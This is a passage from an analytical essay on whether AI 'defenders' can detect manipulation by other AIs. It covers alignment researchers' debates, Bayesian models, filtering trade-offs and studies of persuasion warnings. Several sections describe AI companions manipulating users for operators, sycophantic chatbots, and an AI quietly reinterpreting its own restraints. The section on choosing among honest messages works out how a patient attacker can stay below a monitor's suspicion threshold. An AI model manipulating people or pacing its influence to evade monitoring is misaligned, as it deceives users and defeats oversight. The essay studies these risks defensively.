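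Christiano agreed that these were real problems, but considered them much less urgent than making AI corrigible. He asked whether Dai thought AI would distort people's values more than other technology does. Dai expected it would, because once superintelligent AIs exist, all or most communication between people will probably pass through them. Christiano answered that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries have plausibly done more than AI will to alter people's values in ways they didn't endorse. This comparison makes drifting values seem less alarming when an AI is trying to keep the drift small, as he expected an aligned AI to do. It is less reassuring for someone whose AI companion is working for an operator who wants her values to drift.

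### Does manipulation have an exact definition?

Steven Byrnes goes further than Armstrong. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he guesses that manipulation has no exact definition that would be useful for aligning AI, because the everyday concept rests on mistaken intuitions about free will.

His explanation starts with how people understand each other. Someone who watches a friend drink coffee can't predict each movement of her hand, but can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth. People make sense of this by imagining a self that wants the coffee, and they treat the wanting as a starting point with no earlier cause. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the action to Bob's will instead of hers and say that he manipulated her.

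Byrnes argues that no such starting points exist. Even a person's deepest desires come from her biology, her surroundings and other people, so every chain of causes eventually leads outside her. The better an observer can predict someone, the less sense it makes to say that she decided rather than her circumstances. Programmers don't ask whether they are letting their software express itself, and Byrnes suspects that very capable AIs will increasingly see people the same way. An AI that relied on this concept to restrain itself might find that the concept no longer applied to anything.

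He adds that people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. Books on the subject use favourable titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People* rather than promising to teach manipulation. Byrnes fears that an AI with a strong goal of its own would judge its own influence in a similar way. It could gradually change what people consider acceptable and sincerely think of this as helpful advice.

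A concept with confused origins might still have a precise relative, as Byrnes accepts many everyday ideas about physics do. His case therefore depends on the failure of the definitions he examines, such as Harms's penalty on changed values and the idea of an AI with no stake in what people believe. Another candidate is "Vingean agency", which Abram Demski has discussed. Something is an agent in this sense if an observer can predict its results better than the steps it takes to reach them. Protecting someone's agency would then mean preserving her ability to reach her goals in ways that others can't foresee. But if an AI brainwashed her into wanting paperclips and she invented a clever plan for making them, she would be as much of an agent as before. Penalising AIs for having a large impact on the world doesn't help either, because good advice can also have a large impact.

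Several readers thought Byrnes had given up too early. One described deception, without mentioning free will, as one party saying something false or incomplete, which leads the other to form a wrong belief and act on it in a way that serves the first party's preferences. This covers the medicine claim well but is less useful for the ethics talk, where the arguments may be sound. Byrnes replied that the example still relies partly on an observer who sympathises with the victim and sees the exchange as bad. Another reader thought the problem had no perfect solution but that people could judge well enough where the line falls. Byrnes had considered training an AI on such judgements but worried that the AI could slowly change them.

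A third reader proposed replacing the concept of manipulation with "legitimacy". People usually trust the opinions they will hold after learning more, but not the ones they will hold when drunk. Many people refuse to try heroin even though they expect to enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider that a legitimate way for their wants to change. The reader suggested training a fast AI to predict where a slow but trustworthy process of changing one's mind would lead. This resembles Tarsney's plan to train defensive systems on the conclusions people reach after sustained inquiry. But the reader expected a full account of what makes a change legitimate to be as complex as human values, which is close to Armstrong's third premise.

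### How a mind keeps its own parts in order

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes by arguing that an exact definition probably does exist. He thinks that general intelligence works by dividing problems into smaller ones and giving each to another copy of the same problem-solving process. A part working on one small problem could often do better by taking over the other parts and making them work on it too. If this happened all the time, the system would be too disorganised to solve anything complicated, so any general intelligence built this way must have some means of stopping its parts from manipulating one another. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this, which people may already use without being able to describe it. He calls his argument "frustratingly non-constructive" because it suggests that the definition exists but doesn't supply one.

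Byrnes tested the idea on a man with a wet wool sweater who wants to look nice when he goes out in ten minutes. A very hot dryer would dry the sweater fastest but would shrink it. Byrnes asked why the part of the man's mind that is focused on drying doesn't delete the goal of looking nice. He answered that the mind has no such separate parts, and that the larger goal stays in the background while the man thinks about the dryer. Wentworth corrected the example, saying that the drying part would gain nothing by deleting the other goal but would gain by drawing attention away from it. This does happen to people who get so caught up in a small task that they forget what it was for.

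If Wentworth is right, researchers might find the definition by studying how capable minds are organised, without first settling what people ought to value. But that definition may not apply to people. The parts of one mind serve a common purpose, which gives a standard for judging whether one part has hijacked another. The man, for example, wanted to look nice and now has a shrunken sweater. The student and her companion's operator have no common purpose, and the student is still working out her own. Byrnes makes a similar point about an AI that only wants paperclips. Such an AI can count any change to its goals as bad because the change would lead to fewer paperclips, but people who object to manipulation don't yet know what they want in the long run and care about how they find out.

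### Judging someone else's messages

All these arguments concern how an AI should treat its own user. A defender also has to judge messages from other senders, whom it usually can't question, and this strengthens some of the premises and weakens others.

The first premise becomes stronger when the sender is hostile. An honest valet only has to avoid the methods he recognises as wrong, whereas a hostile sender will look for methods that aren't on the defender's list. The best replies to that premise also stop working. Christiano's test relies on a user who can correct the AI after hearing its answer, but a defender that asked the supplement seller's chatbot about its aims would get whatever answer the seller had prepared. Shah hoped to train AIs to have good motives, but a defender can't train the sender. It would see only the advice about administrative costs, not whether the adviser was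 thinking of the billionaire's frugality or his own convenience. Trustworthy records of the sender's instructions would provide some evidence of motive, but without them the defender has to judge by methods and outcomes.

The second premise becomes weaker because a defender usually controls much less of what a person sees than the valet does. The valet affects the will whichever photographs he brings. An advisor can show the voter the missing traffic finding without deciding how she should vote. It needs to recognise that something important is missing, which is easier than knowing the best outcome. Tarsney's standard works like Armstrong's safe, since the defender can refer to whatever the voter would endorse after reading both sides, even though nobody yet knows what that is. But the defender does have to know which documents count as both sides.

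The third premise requires more theory in some cases than in others. The man with high blood pressure wants to stay healthy, and no plausible theory of his values would make the false claim about the capsules good for him. The voter may have to say how much she cares about the next town, but she can probably do that. The student can't settle the matter so easily, because the companion is helping to form the values by which she will later judge it, as the valet does when he teaches the billionaire about charities. The woman who is guilt-tripped is somewhere in between, since she may know that she doesn't want to give but be unsure whether she ought to want to.

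A defender is also a kind of valet. A filter decides which messages its user sees, much as the valet decides which albums to bring. An advisor that comments for several years on everything she reads could change her values more than any one sender could, even if all its comments were accurate. Armstrong's argument therefore applies to the defender's behaviour. The replies to it also apply, because the user can ask her defender what it is trying to achieve, and its developers can train it to want to help. That training may make the defender trustworthy without giving it a reliable method for recognising manipulation by others.

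Byrnes was worried about an AI that uses a concept of manipulation to restrain itself and gradually reinterprets that concept. For sorting other people's messages, though, a rough concept can be good enough as long as people check the results, just as courts manage with rough definitions of fraud. But a strong attacker could search for messages that fall outside the rough concept and still do what the user would have wanted to prevent.

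### Defence and safe general AI

The argument is therefore strong for messages about what to value. If it holds, a defender would need much of the same theory as the builders of a safe general AI, who also have to know what people value and which changes to those values count as improvements. Beth Barnes also thought that protection would very likely require progress on alignment, but her reason was that it is harder to train an AI to explain things correctly than to train one to persuade. Better training methods might solve her problem for the capsules and the bypass without a theory of values, but they wouldn't settle what counts as a correct explanation of our duties to animals.

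Dai argued for a closer connection in a discussion with Christiano and Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher. He said that an AI clearly isn't benign if it causes its user to reach false philosophical conclusions, whether it misleads her itself or lets through messages from other AIs that do. Christiano disagreed about the second case. He compared such an AI to a window, which is benign but doesn't protect anyone from what they see through it. Dai considered protecting the user's beliefs part of what makes an AI safe, while Christiano considered it a separate question of how well the AI does in a conflict. Christiano still hoped that an AI that was both benign and powerful might be enough.

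Dai believed the missing knowledge belonged to metaphilosophy, the study of which ways of reasoning reliably lead to true answers in philosophy, including ethics. Philosophers can't easily check their ideas with experiments or proofs, and without such checks people's opinions tend to drift apart, as they do in politics and religion. He expected it would probably take decades to understand the subject well enough to build it into an AI, even after someone found a promising approach. AI systems can already out-argue champion debaters, so people need protection sooner than that.

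Taylor suggested that an AI could protect people without first knowing what they value. It could house a group of them in a secure box with everything they need, acquire as much power as possible while keeping the box intact, and ask them after 100 years what to do next. It would only have to know how to keep them safe while they thought. Dai replied that other AIs would try to get a manipulative message into the box, and that it would be hard to define "secure" without leaving a loophole. Christiano answered that the AI could refuse to pass on any messages. This avoids having to tell argument from manipulation, but it blocks both, and an ordinary user needs a defender because she wants to keep hearing from other people.

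A further difficulty is that safe AI may also depend on defence. If an AI takes its user's current wishes as its guide, as Christiano proposed, it will serve those wishes even after another system has distorted them. Developers who train AIs on human judgements have the same problem, because those judgements can be distorted too. Safe AI would then require people to be well defended, and defending them well would require a theory of human values.

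Armstrong was also working on partial measures, which he compared to training wheels. These were AIs that answer accurately, AIs that have no incentive to influence people in certain ways, and adversarial AIs that reveal whatever is being hidden about a proposal. He wanted people to use these systems as advisers while working out a proper theory of human values. An adversarial AI could find the traffic report that the campaign's assistant left out. It could also give the student the best objections to her companion's arguments, but it couldn't tell her which side was right.

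## The argument that matching the attacker's ability is enough

Armstrong's argument implies that a defender needs a theory of human values to recognise the subtlest manipulation. Paul Christiano has argued that a defender needs much less, provided that it is as capable and as well informed as the attacker. He made this argument in a discussion with Wei Dai in the comments on his story *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021).

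In the story, AI systems run factories, investments and defence, and people judge them by results because they can no longer follow the details. For a time, AI watchdogs can explain which developments are dangerous. Later, people can't tell well-founded warnings from bogus ones, and auditors trained to be sceptical always report a problem but can never demonstrate it. An advisor that warned about manipulation could become useless in the same way. If it were rewarded in training for finding manipulation, it might warn about every message, and its user would stop reading the warnings.

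Dai asked why the people in the story hadn't already gone collectively insane from AI-powered propaganda. Christiano replied that their AIs were still good enough to keep it away from most of them. Dai wondered how the AIs could do this unless everyone cut off contact with all but a trusted group of people and AIs.

Christiano imagined several protections. He would ignore messages from strangers, and attackers usually couldn't force him to look at anything. Senders who wanted his attention would put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, so an attack would cost them something even if defenders rarely caught it. For example, if a manipulative message earns its sender 5p on average and defenders catch one in a hundred, any deposit above £5 makes sending such messages unprofitable. Someone would still have to decide which messages forfeit the deposit. Automated systems would also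 read most messages before he did and tell him what effect the sender intended. Christiano considered this filtering a minor part of the protection, but it seemed the most important part to Dai, who asked how it could work.

### Recognising and producing manipulation

Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. Suppose an attacker drafts a thousand messages, predicts how the user would respond to each, and sends the one most likely to get the response he wants. An equally capable defender can make the same prediction when the message arrives, and has to make it only for that message. If the message is likely to get the user to do something for a reason she wouldn't endorse, the defender can withhold it, add a caveat or report the sender.

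His one big caveat was that a defender has to be ready for every line of attack, while the attacker needs only one that works. Deposits and liability would partly make up for this. He compared the problem to computer security and thought it might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, though not especially hard in principle. Rohin Shah had expressed a similar hope in another discussion with Dai, but added that he hadn't thought about it much and that defence might be a lot harder than attack.

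The argument depends heavily on the words "for a reason she wouldn't endorse". The attacker only has to predict what the target will do. The defender also has to judge her reason for doing it, and the attacker may know nothing about that. The supplement seller knows that his capsules can't replace the tablets, so a defender that knew everything he knew could recognise the lie. But the operator of the companion in the ethics talk may have no idea whether his conclusion about animals is right, so a defender could know everything he knows and still not know whether the student is making a mistake.

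### The user's judgement as evidence

Christiano used a simple model to show why matching the attacker's ability might be enough even when nobody knows the right answer. In the model, X is the judgement the user would reach by idealised deliberation, X′ is the judgement she actually reaches, and X″ is the defender's estimate of X. The defender can't observe X, so it observes X′ and treats it as evidence of X. An attacker who wants to change what the defender does for the user sends her a message that distorts X′, hoping to distort X″ too.

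Suppose X is the student's answer to whether eating meat is wrong, and the defender begins with a probability of 0.5 that X is yes. After talking to the companion, students like her say yes 95% of the time if X is yes, and 70% of the time if X is no. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If she says yes, the defender calculates:

P(X is yes | she says yes) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 0.475 / 0.825 ≈ 0.58

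If she says no in spite of the companion's efforts, that is stronger evidence:

P(X is yes | she says no) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.025 / 0.175 ≈ 0.14

She says yes 82.5% of the time, so the defender's estimate averages 0.825 × 0.576 + 0.175 × 0.143 = 0.5, its starting value. Christiano's main result is that if the defender knows what the attacker knows, the attacker can't expect the message to move X″ in any particular direction, however well it works on the user.

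The message still does damage. The table compares that damage with what might happen without the companion, assuming students would then say yes 80% of the time if X is yes and 20% of the time if X is no.

| | Without the companion | With the companion |
|---|---|---|
| The student says yes | 50% | 82.5% |
| Defender's estimate after a yes | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Defender's estimate after a no | 0.20 | 0.14 |
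| Defender's best guess about X is right | 80% | 62.5% |

Christiano also concludes that if a message shifts the user's judgement in a direction the attacker could predict, the defender knows that her judgement has become less informative. That is true in the table, but not in general. The eager teacher can predict that her pupil will end up saying that there is no largest prime number, yet the lesson improves his judgement, because he was only guessing before. To tell the teacher from the companion, the defender has to compare the direction of the shift with what it already believes about X. It can check a proof about prime numbers, but it has no equally reliable way to check a claim about the duties people owe to animals.

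The model also protects only the defender's estimate, not the user's belief. The student still says yes in 70% of the cases where she would reject the conclusion after idealised deliberation. A defender managing her money wouldn't rush to give her savings to the operator's favourite cause, but she would still be convinced, and the defender would have to explain why it was ignoring her.

An attacker can also gain without moving the average estimate, much as the prosecutor did by designing the investigation for the judge. Suppose the defender acts on the student's conclusion whenever its estimate is above 0.55. The defender acts 50% of the time without the companion and 82.5% of the time with it, because 0.58 is just above the threshold. A higher threshold would prevent this, just as a stricter rule would have helped the judge.

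### Knowing the 95% and the 70%

The defender's estimate stays at 0.5 on average only because the defender knows how the companion affects students in each case. If it wrongly assumed that the usual 80% and 20% still applied, it would raise its estimate to 0.8 after every yes and lower it to 0.2 after every no. Since the companion gets a yes 82.5% of the time, the estimate would average about 0.70, and the companion would have influenced the defender as well as the student.

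The defender couldn't find the right figures just by watching many similar students. It could learn that 82.5% of them say yes after talking to the companion, but that total would be the same if students said yes 95% of the time when X is yes and 70% when it is no, or 100% and 65%, or 82.5% either way, in which case a yes is no evidence about X. To find out which pair is correct, the defender needs some cases in which it already knows X.

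Such cases exist for the capsules, because medical trials show which claims are false and researchers can count how many people believe them anyway. For the ethics talk, the defender would need to know what at least some students would conclude after idealised deliberation, which has no agreed definition. Christiano lists the missing definition as one of three complications. Another is that an AI which defers to its user does more than treat her judgement as evidence. The third is that other people's opinions are also evidence about X, and an attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't.

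A defender that has no idea what the figures are could still protect itself by treating the student's answer as no evidence. The companion then couldn't move its estimate, but neither could an honest philosophy tutor with a good argument. Matching the attacker's ability can keep the attacker from moving the estimate, but the defender also needs to know something about when people reason well to learn from honest argument.

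### Choosing among honest messages

Dai asked how this would work against a patient attacker. He imagined telling his AI to talk to Christiano in his name, over a very long time if necessary, to get Christiano to believe some moral theory and spread it to his friends. The AI was to raise as little suspicion as possible. Dai asked how Christiano's defender would tell this from a normal conversation about morality, and he wanted an example of a sentence the defender might say.

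Christiano answered that it depended on the attack. If a message would lead him to a false conclusion, the defender should explain the error, and if it contained a threat, the defender should help him follow his own policy on threats. Dai instead had in mind an attack that would look like an ordinary conversation about philosophy, with an AI choosing each contribution for its effect.

Christiano then suggested a simple version, in which the attacker drafts a few things that a person might plausibly say and sends whichever pushes the target hardest towards the chosen conclusion. An honest speaker could have written any of these messages, but sending one is an attack because the attacker withheld the others.

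The effect is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Suppose that honest messages on a topic can push the listener in either direction, and that the pushes follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero. If the sender drafts four independent messages and sends the one that pushes furthest in the direction they want, the average push in that direction is about 1.03 standard deviations (the usual unit for how much the messages vary).

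One such message proves nothing, because about 15% of honest messages push at least that hard. But the average of nine honest messages would typically be within a third of a standard deviation of zero. This typical error is the standard error, 1/√9 ≈ 0.33. The attacker's nine messages average 1.03, so

1.03 / 0.33 ≈ 3.1 standard errors

Only about one honest conversation in a thousand would drift that far in the same direction by chance. Christiano expected a defender to notice such a pattern after a few messages and to treat further pushes in that direction as particularly harmful.

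A patient attacker can get further before a monitor reaches the same level of suspicion by pushing less with each message. If he drafts only two messages each time and sends the stronger, the average push falls to 0.56, and it takes about 29 messages instead of nine to reach three standard errors. By then the pushes add up to about 16 standard deviations, compared with about nine for the attacker who chose among four. The companion in the ethics talk has three weeks, plenty of time for 29 messages.

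A more basic problem is that this test can mistake an honest speaker for an attacker. Suppose the conclusion is well supported, so that honest messages push towards it by 1.03 standard deviations on average. Nine honest messages would then show the same drift as the attacker's nine. The attacker's messages would vary a little less, because he has thrown away the weak ones, but nine messages are too few to show this reliably. To tell the two speakers apart, the defender needs to know what unselected conversation about the topic would look like.

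Christiano acknowledged that a defender matching the attacker's ability can't see the drafts the attacker discarded. It can tell which of two messages is more persuasive, but it may not know whether a message is surprisingly persuasive or simply gives good reasons. He thought this problem could arise only when the right answer depended on things that other people know and the user and her defender don't, or when the defender had to defer to deliberation that involved other people. In other cases, the defender could judge the messages on their merits and say what was wrong with them.

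That seems right for the bypass. The defender can draft its own answers to the voter's question, find the traffic study, and see that nearly any honest selection would have mentioned the next town. It couldn't do the same with a former slaughterhouse worker's account of how the animals behaved, because it doesn't know what else he could have mentioned. The companion has no private memories to select from, so a defender could write its own versions of the talk about animals and duty. But Christiano's example assumes that natural, unselected conversation leads to a result the person would endorse. If ordinary moral conversation already leads people astray, or if the defender's drafts lean the same way as the companion's, the comparison won't reveal the error.

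### Errors that neither side can detect

Dai's main objection is that the companion might convince the student of a false philosophical claim when neither she nor her defender can detect the mistake. Suppose the companion argues that an animal that makes no plans for the future loses nothing by dying painlessly. Philosophers disagree about this. A defender could list the standard objections, but Dai believes it couldn't tell which side is right without a solution to metaphilosophy.

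Making the defender as intelligent as the attacker doesn't remove the objection, because the defender has to be good at philosophy and the attacker only has to be persuasive. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with Dai, discusses whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science. If it does, an attacker and a defender could be equally capable by most tests and equally bad at philosophy, but that weakness would put only the defender at a disadvantage.

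In a later comment, Dai wrote that solving such problems seems to require a breakthrough in how to deliberate about values, with a solution so convincing that everyone eventually agrees with it. Universal agreement would be weak evidence that the solution was right, since a sufficiently persuasive AI could also produce it. Philosophy may also have no single correct method, in which case the defender would sometimes be trying to estimate an X that doesn't exist.

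Christiano's model partly answers this. If the attacker doesn't know whether his conclusion is true either, and the defender is realistic about how often people accept bad philosophical arguments, the attacker still can't expect to move X″. The defender needs only a good estimate of how often students wrongly accept arguments like the one about painless death, and doesn't have to find the flaw in that argument. But nobody can measure this rate without some philosophical questions with known answers, so a milder form of Dai's objection still applies.

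### Filters that expect too little change

Dai guessed that Christiano's filter might rely on a model of what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say, and treat anything unlikely as possible evidence that an attacker had compromised him. Christiano replied that he preferred to examine a message's effects directly rather than estimate whether the speaker was malicious or compromised. He later agreed that his proposal would look a lot like Dai's against an attacker who selects among natural messages.

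Dai worried that people also change their minds for good reasons, and that a filter of this type would have to predict those changes too. Suppose the student spends a summer on a farm, thinks hard about what she saw, and decides to give up meat. Nothing she has said before suggests this. When she writes to her brother about it, her own AI warns her that the message will make his AI suspect manipulation and may lead it to block her in future. It asks whether she still wants to send it.

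She might decide to write about the weather instead. If millions of people made the same choice, moral progress would depend more on which opinions filters predicted than on what people had worked out. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if every filter worked to protect its user. The people silenced would mostly be those whose opinions had changed in unusual ways, including reformers as well as victims of manipulation.

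In 2021 Dai saw nobody working on models that could predict such changes well. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues addressed a related problem in 2024 with ProgressGym, an experimental framework for AI systems that learn how human morality has progressed. They wanted to keep AI from reinforcing today's moral blind spots and making them permanent. A defender trained this way might be less suspicious of reformers. But it could judge only whether a new opinion resembles earlier moral progress, after someone had decided which earlier changes were progress.

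### Mistakes that become permanent

A bad filter is more worrying if people can't fix it later, and Dai thought they might lose the ability to. To improve the defender's model of honest conversation, people would have to discuss it with others, and each proposed correction could be an attempt to weaken the defence. If the student's brother had a filter that flagged too many of vegetarians' arguments as manipulation, it would probably also flag her explanation of the mistake.

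People might also choose to make their present values permanent. Someone frightened by AI persuasion could ask her defender to protect her from drift in her values, though neither of them could tell drift from philosophical progress. Or she could write her current values into an AI as its fixed goal. Either step would stop manipulators from changing those values, but it would also prevent her from correcting mistakes she had already made.

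Christiano guessed that bad deliberation would reduce the potential value of the future by about 20%, while Dai put the loss at well over 50%. Both figures are personal guesses about something nobody can measure. Christiano attributed half of his 20% to errors that the wisest people alive could avoid. He thought the main cause of that half would be the ability to lock in a bad view, and he favoured restricting some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. Dai said he couldn't talk some people close to him out of believing that an American election had been stolen, but he conceded that he had no direct evidence that such errors last forever.

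### Postponing moral questions

During the discussion, Christiano realised that he and Dai had been imagining different attacks. He had been thinking of people going about their ordinary business, while Dai was thinking of people trying to answer hard moral questions together when some of them were sabotaging the effort. In response to Dai's problem, Christiano said he hoped people could put off moral deliberation until the rapid technological change was over, since the dangerous period in his scenario is short.

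Meanwhile, AI systems would compete on people's behalf, earning money for them and keeping them safe, so that nobody would lose out by taking time over moral questions. The defender could follow a simple rule of not treating talk from untrusted sources as evidence about what is good, and relying on carefully chosen sources for any new moral progress. In the model, the student's yes after three weeks with the companion would then not change X″.

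This rule doesn't require a theory of good moral reasoning, because the defender needs to know only which sources to trust. But it doesn't try to separate argument from manipulation where that is hardest, so an honest stranger with a good moral argument is treated the same as the companion. The rule is still much narrower than cutting off contact. The student could keep reading about medicine and bypasses, and could even enjoy talking with the companion, as long as the defender didn't treat her new opinions about animals as long-term instructions.

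Christiano himself doubted that people would go along with postponement. They might keep arguing about morality on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them from the consequences. He was more worried about this than about whether communities could regain each other's trust afterwards. His worry seems justified, because many moral questions have to be answered soon. The student has to decide what to eat tonight, and voters have to decide about wars and welfare while the technology is changing. Postponement is more realistic for irreversible commitments, such as writing a moral theory into an AI that will act on it for centuries.

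Even afterwards, people would need each other to think well. Christiano pointed out elsewhere that others know things we don't, find the best arguments for views we would never have taken seriously, and help keep us sane. But they also have a motive to be selective about what they tell us. Two people could avoid this by thinking separately for a long time, but either might become hostile before they met again. Christiano admitted he had no clean solution.

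Another option is for people to agree early on not to manipulate each other in certain ways. Dai thought a sane civilisation would already have many researchers working out how to define manipulation for such agreements and how to enforce them. He allowed that if they succeeded, preventing most of the loss from bad deliberation might not require solving metaphilosophy in the technical sense. This is a significant concession from the main critic of the parity argument, but it depends on finding a workable definition of manipulation.

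### Which questions parity can settle

Parity is most useful when the attack depends on a mistake that the attacker knows about. The supplement seller must at least suspect that his claim would fail a check, and a defender that knows as much as he does can explain why. Parity also helps in the bypass case if it includes access to the campaign's documents. A brilliant defender that hadn't seen the traffic finding would know less than a mediocre campaign assistant that had, so when an attack relies on selected facts, the defender's information matters more than its intelligence.

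The defender may be better than the attacker at judging what the user herself wants. The charity's fundraiser knows that shame often works, but a defender that has helped the woman with her budget for years may know that she gives generously every December and regrets donations made under pressure, so it could better predict her considered judgement. But if she is unsure whether she ought to give more, knowing her habits won't settle the question.

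Private knowledge held by other people is harder to handle, because the defender can neither check it nor draft realistic alternatives. The user has to rely on the speaker's reputation, or on deposits and liability that make lying expensive. Those protections work for a builder who says he has inspected the roof, because the user will eventually find out whether it leaks. They work less well for the slaughterhouse worker, whose memories may never be testable.

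In the ethics conversation, a defender with ability equal to the attacker's can notice that the companion's messages all argue for the same conclusion, and more forcefully than the defender's own drafts would. It can tell the student this and show her what the companion might have said instead. That could be enough to expose a clumsy operator. But if the conclusion might be right, the defender can't tell her how much of the companion's influence came from selection and how much from good arguments, unless it knows where an honest conversation about animals and duty would have led.

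## Choosing between blocking, warning and asking

In hard cases such as the ethics talk, a defender often suspects manipulation but can't be sure. What it should do next depends on how much harm a mistake would cause. If it deletes messages, it needs a fairly exact definition of manipulation, because the user never sees the deleted messages and can't correct the defender's mistakes. A rougher definition is enough if it only adds a remark.

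The table compares four possible responses.

| Response | What the defender has to know | What happens if the message was honest |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the message | That it is probably manipulative and would do serious harm | The user loses the message and may never learn of the mistake |
| Add context or a counterargument | What the message leaves out, or how the other side would reply | She reads something she didn't need |
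| Warn her and let her decide | That there is some reason for suspicion | She may distrust a good argument |
| Ask her beforehand which kinds of influence she accepts | How to recognise the kinds she named | She may miss something she would have wanted, but by her own rule |

An advisor can add context without deciding whether manipulation occurred. It can show the voter the traffic finding that the campaign's assistant left out, whether or not the omission was deliberate.

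### When a flag justifies blocking

The figures in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that 1% of the messages a user receives are manipulative, and that a filter flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are manipulative, and the filter flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones. The probability that a flagged message is manipulative is

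90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 0.15

So the filter is wrong about 85% of the messages it flags, simply because honest messages are so much more common.

Now suppose that missing a manipulative message does four times as much harm as blocking an honest one. If p is the probability that a message is manipulative, blocking it does less harm than delivering it when

4 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

This is true only if p is above 0.2. A flag raises p only to 0.15, so the filter should not block on a flag alone. If it did, blocking honest messages would cause 495 units of harm and missing 10 manipulative ones would cause another 40, for a total of 535. With no filter, the 100 manipulative messages would cause 400, so the user would be better off without the filter.

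The right choice depends on the sender and the stakes. If 2% of a certain sender's messages were manipulative, a flag from the same filter would raise p to about 0.27, and blocking would be worthwhile. If a miss did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, it would be worthwhile to block whenever p was above 0.05. A defender could therefore block the supplement seller's claim on weaker evidence than it would need to block the campaign's facts about the bypass, because the seller's claim might lead the man to stop taking his tablets.

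A second check also helps a lot if it makes different mistakes. If the filter blocked only messages flagged by two independent checks, each with the same error rates, it would block 81 manipulative messages and about 25 honest ones. But two language models that look for the same list of techniques will often make the same mistakes, so looking up the message's claim would be a better second check.

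A warning does less harm than blocking when the message is honest, so weaker evidence can justify it. Suppose a warning halves the harm from a manipulative message and does a tenth of the harm of blocking when the message is honest. Warning the user about every flagged message would then lower the total harm from 400 to about 270, and a warning would reduce the expected harm whenever p was above 0.05.

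This assumes that people agree on which messages are manipulative. They largely agree about the capsules but not about guilt trips, for example, and where they disagree, nobody can say what the filter's error rates are. This is another reason to prefer a response that does little damage when it is wrong.

### Do warnings protect people?

A short general warning can nearly halve the effect of a persuasive AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans, who discussed politics with an AI instructed to change their opinions. Some of them first read a warning that language models can sound confident, may present information selectively, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The absolute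 reduction was small, about two to three points on a 100-point scale.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue for. This made no detectable difference, so general suspicion may protect people about as well as knowing the AI's aim. The work has not yet been peer reviewed, and none of the participants talked to an honest assistant. Trust in generative AI did not fall significantly. By contrast, in Smith and colleagues' study of DISARM, the interface that labels manipulative tactics, trust in AI in general fell even among people who learned of the manipulation only afterwards.

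Warnings seem to work much less well against flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the chat saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and considered it less objective, but they were about as sure of being in the right as people who saw no banner, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. A small effect is still possible. The banner also didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, which may be why it failed.

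*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar failure in two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues with biased autocomplete suggestions from an AI, and their opinions moved towards the AI's position. Most didn't notice the bias or its influence. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce this shift. The suggestions also influenced people more than the same views presented as ordinary text, perhaps because people had worked the suggestions into their own arguments.

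A warning that comes after a decision may do little even when it is specific. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book and then learned which products had sponsors. The share who kept their book fell by 3.2 percentage points in one condition and by 1.2 in another, and the smaller fall could be due to chance.

These differences may arise because people can prepare to resist an argument for the other side, but have more trouble discounting praise or sentences they helped to write. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this. If this explanation is right, a warning would help the voter more than the student, whose companion has been friendly to her for three weeks.

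Labels that name only a text's author are even weaker. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use AI-generated content to label it (Stanford HAI, *Labeling AI-generated content may not change its persuasiveness*). For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o had written every message, but the researchers told some participants that an expert AI wrote theirs, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

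In a study that Gallegos and colleagues published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, the messages increased support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Almost 95% of the people who saw the AI label believed it, but their opinions changed about as much as those of people who saw no label. The difference was 0.11 points, with a confidence interval from about −1.7 to 2.0.

This doesn't show that readers were careless, because learning that an AI wrote the messages was not a good reason to reject them. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in them.

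### Warnings about honest speakers

A warning that makes people more sceptical of everything will also weaken good arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds, under instructions to stay truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed.

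Without the warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. Among people who had agreed strongly, the warning reduced the share who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. Warned participants still paid attention, and they wrote and argued more. That looks like critical thinking, but they ended up less accurate by the economists' standard.

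We can use these results to roughly check the earlier calculation. Suppose a warning removes 48% of the harm from a manipulative message, as it removed 48% of the persuasion in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, and does 28% as much harm to an honest message as blocking would. Warning about all 585 flagged messages would then prevent about 173 units of harm and cause about 139, so it would still be worth doing, but by a small margin.

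A careful defender should do better than this, since it has no reason to tell users that a chatbot favours their political opponents. But participants in these experiments saw only one warning. Someone who received 100 messages a day would get about six warnings from this filter, five of them false, and would probably soon stop reading them.

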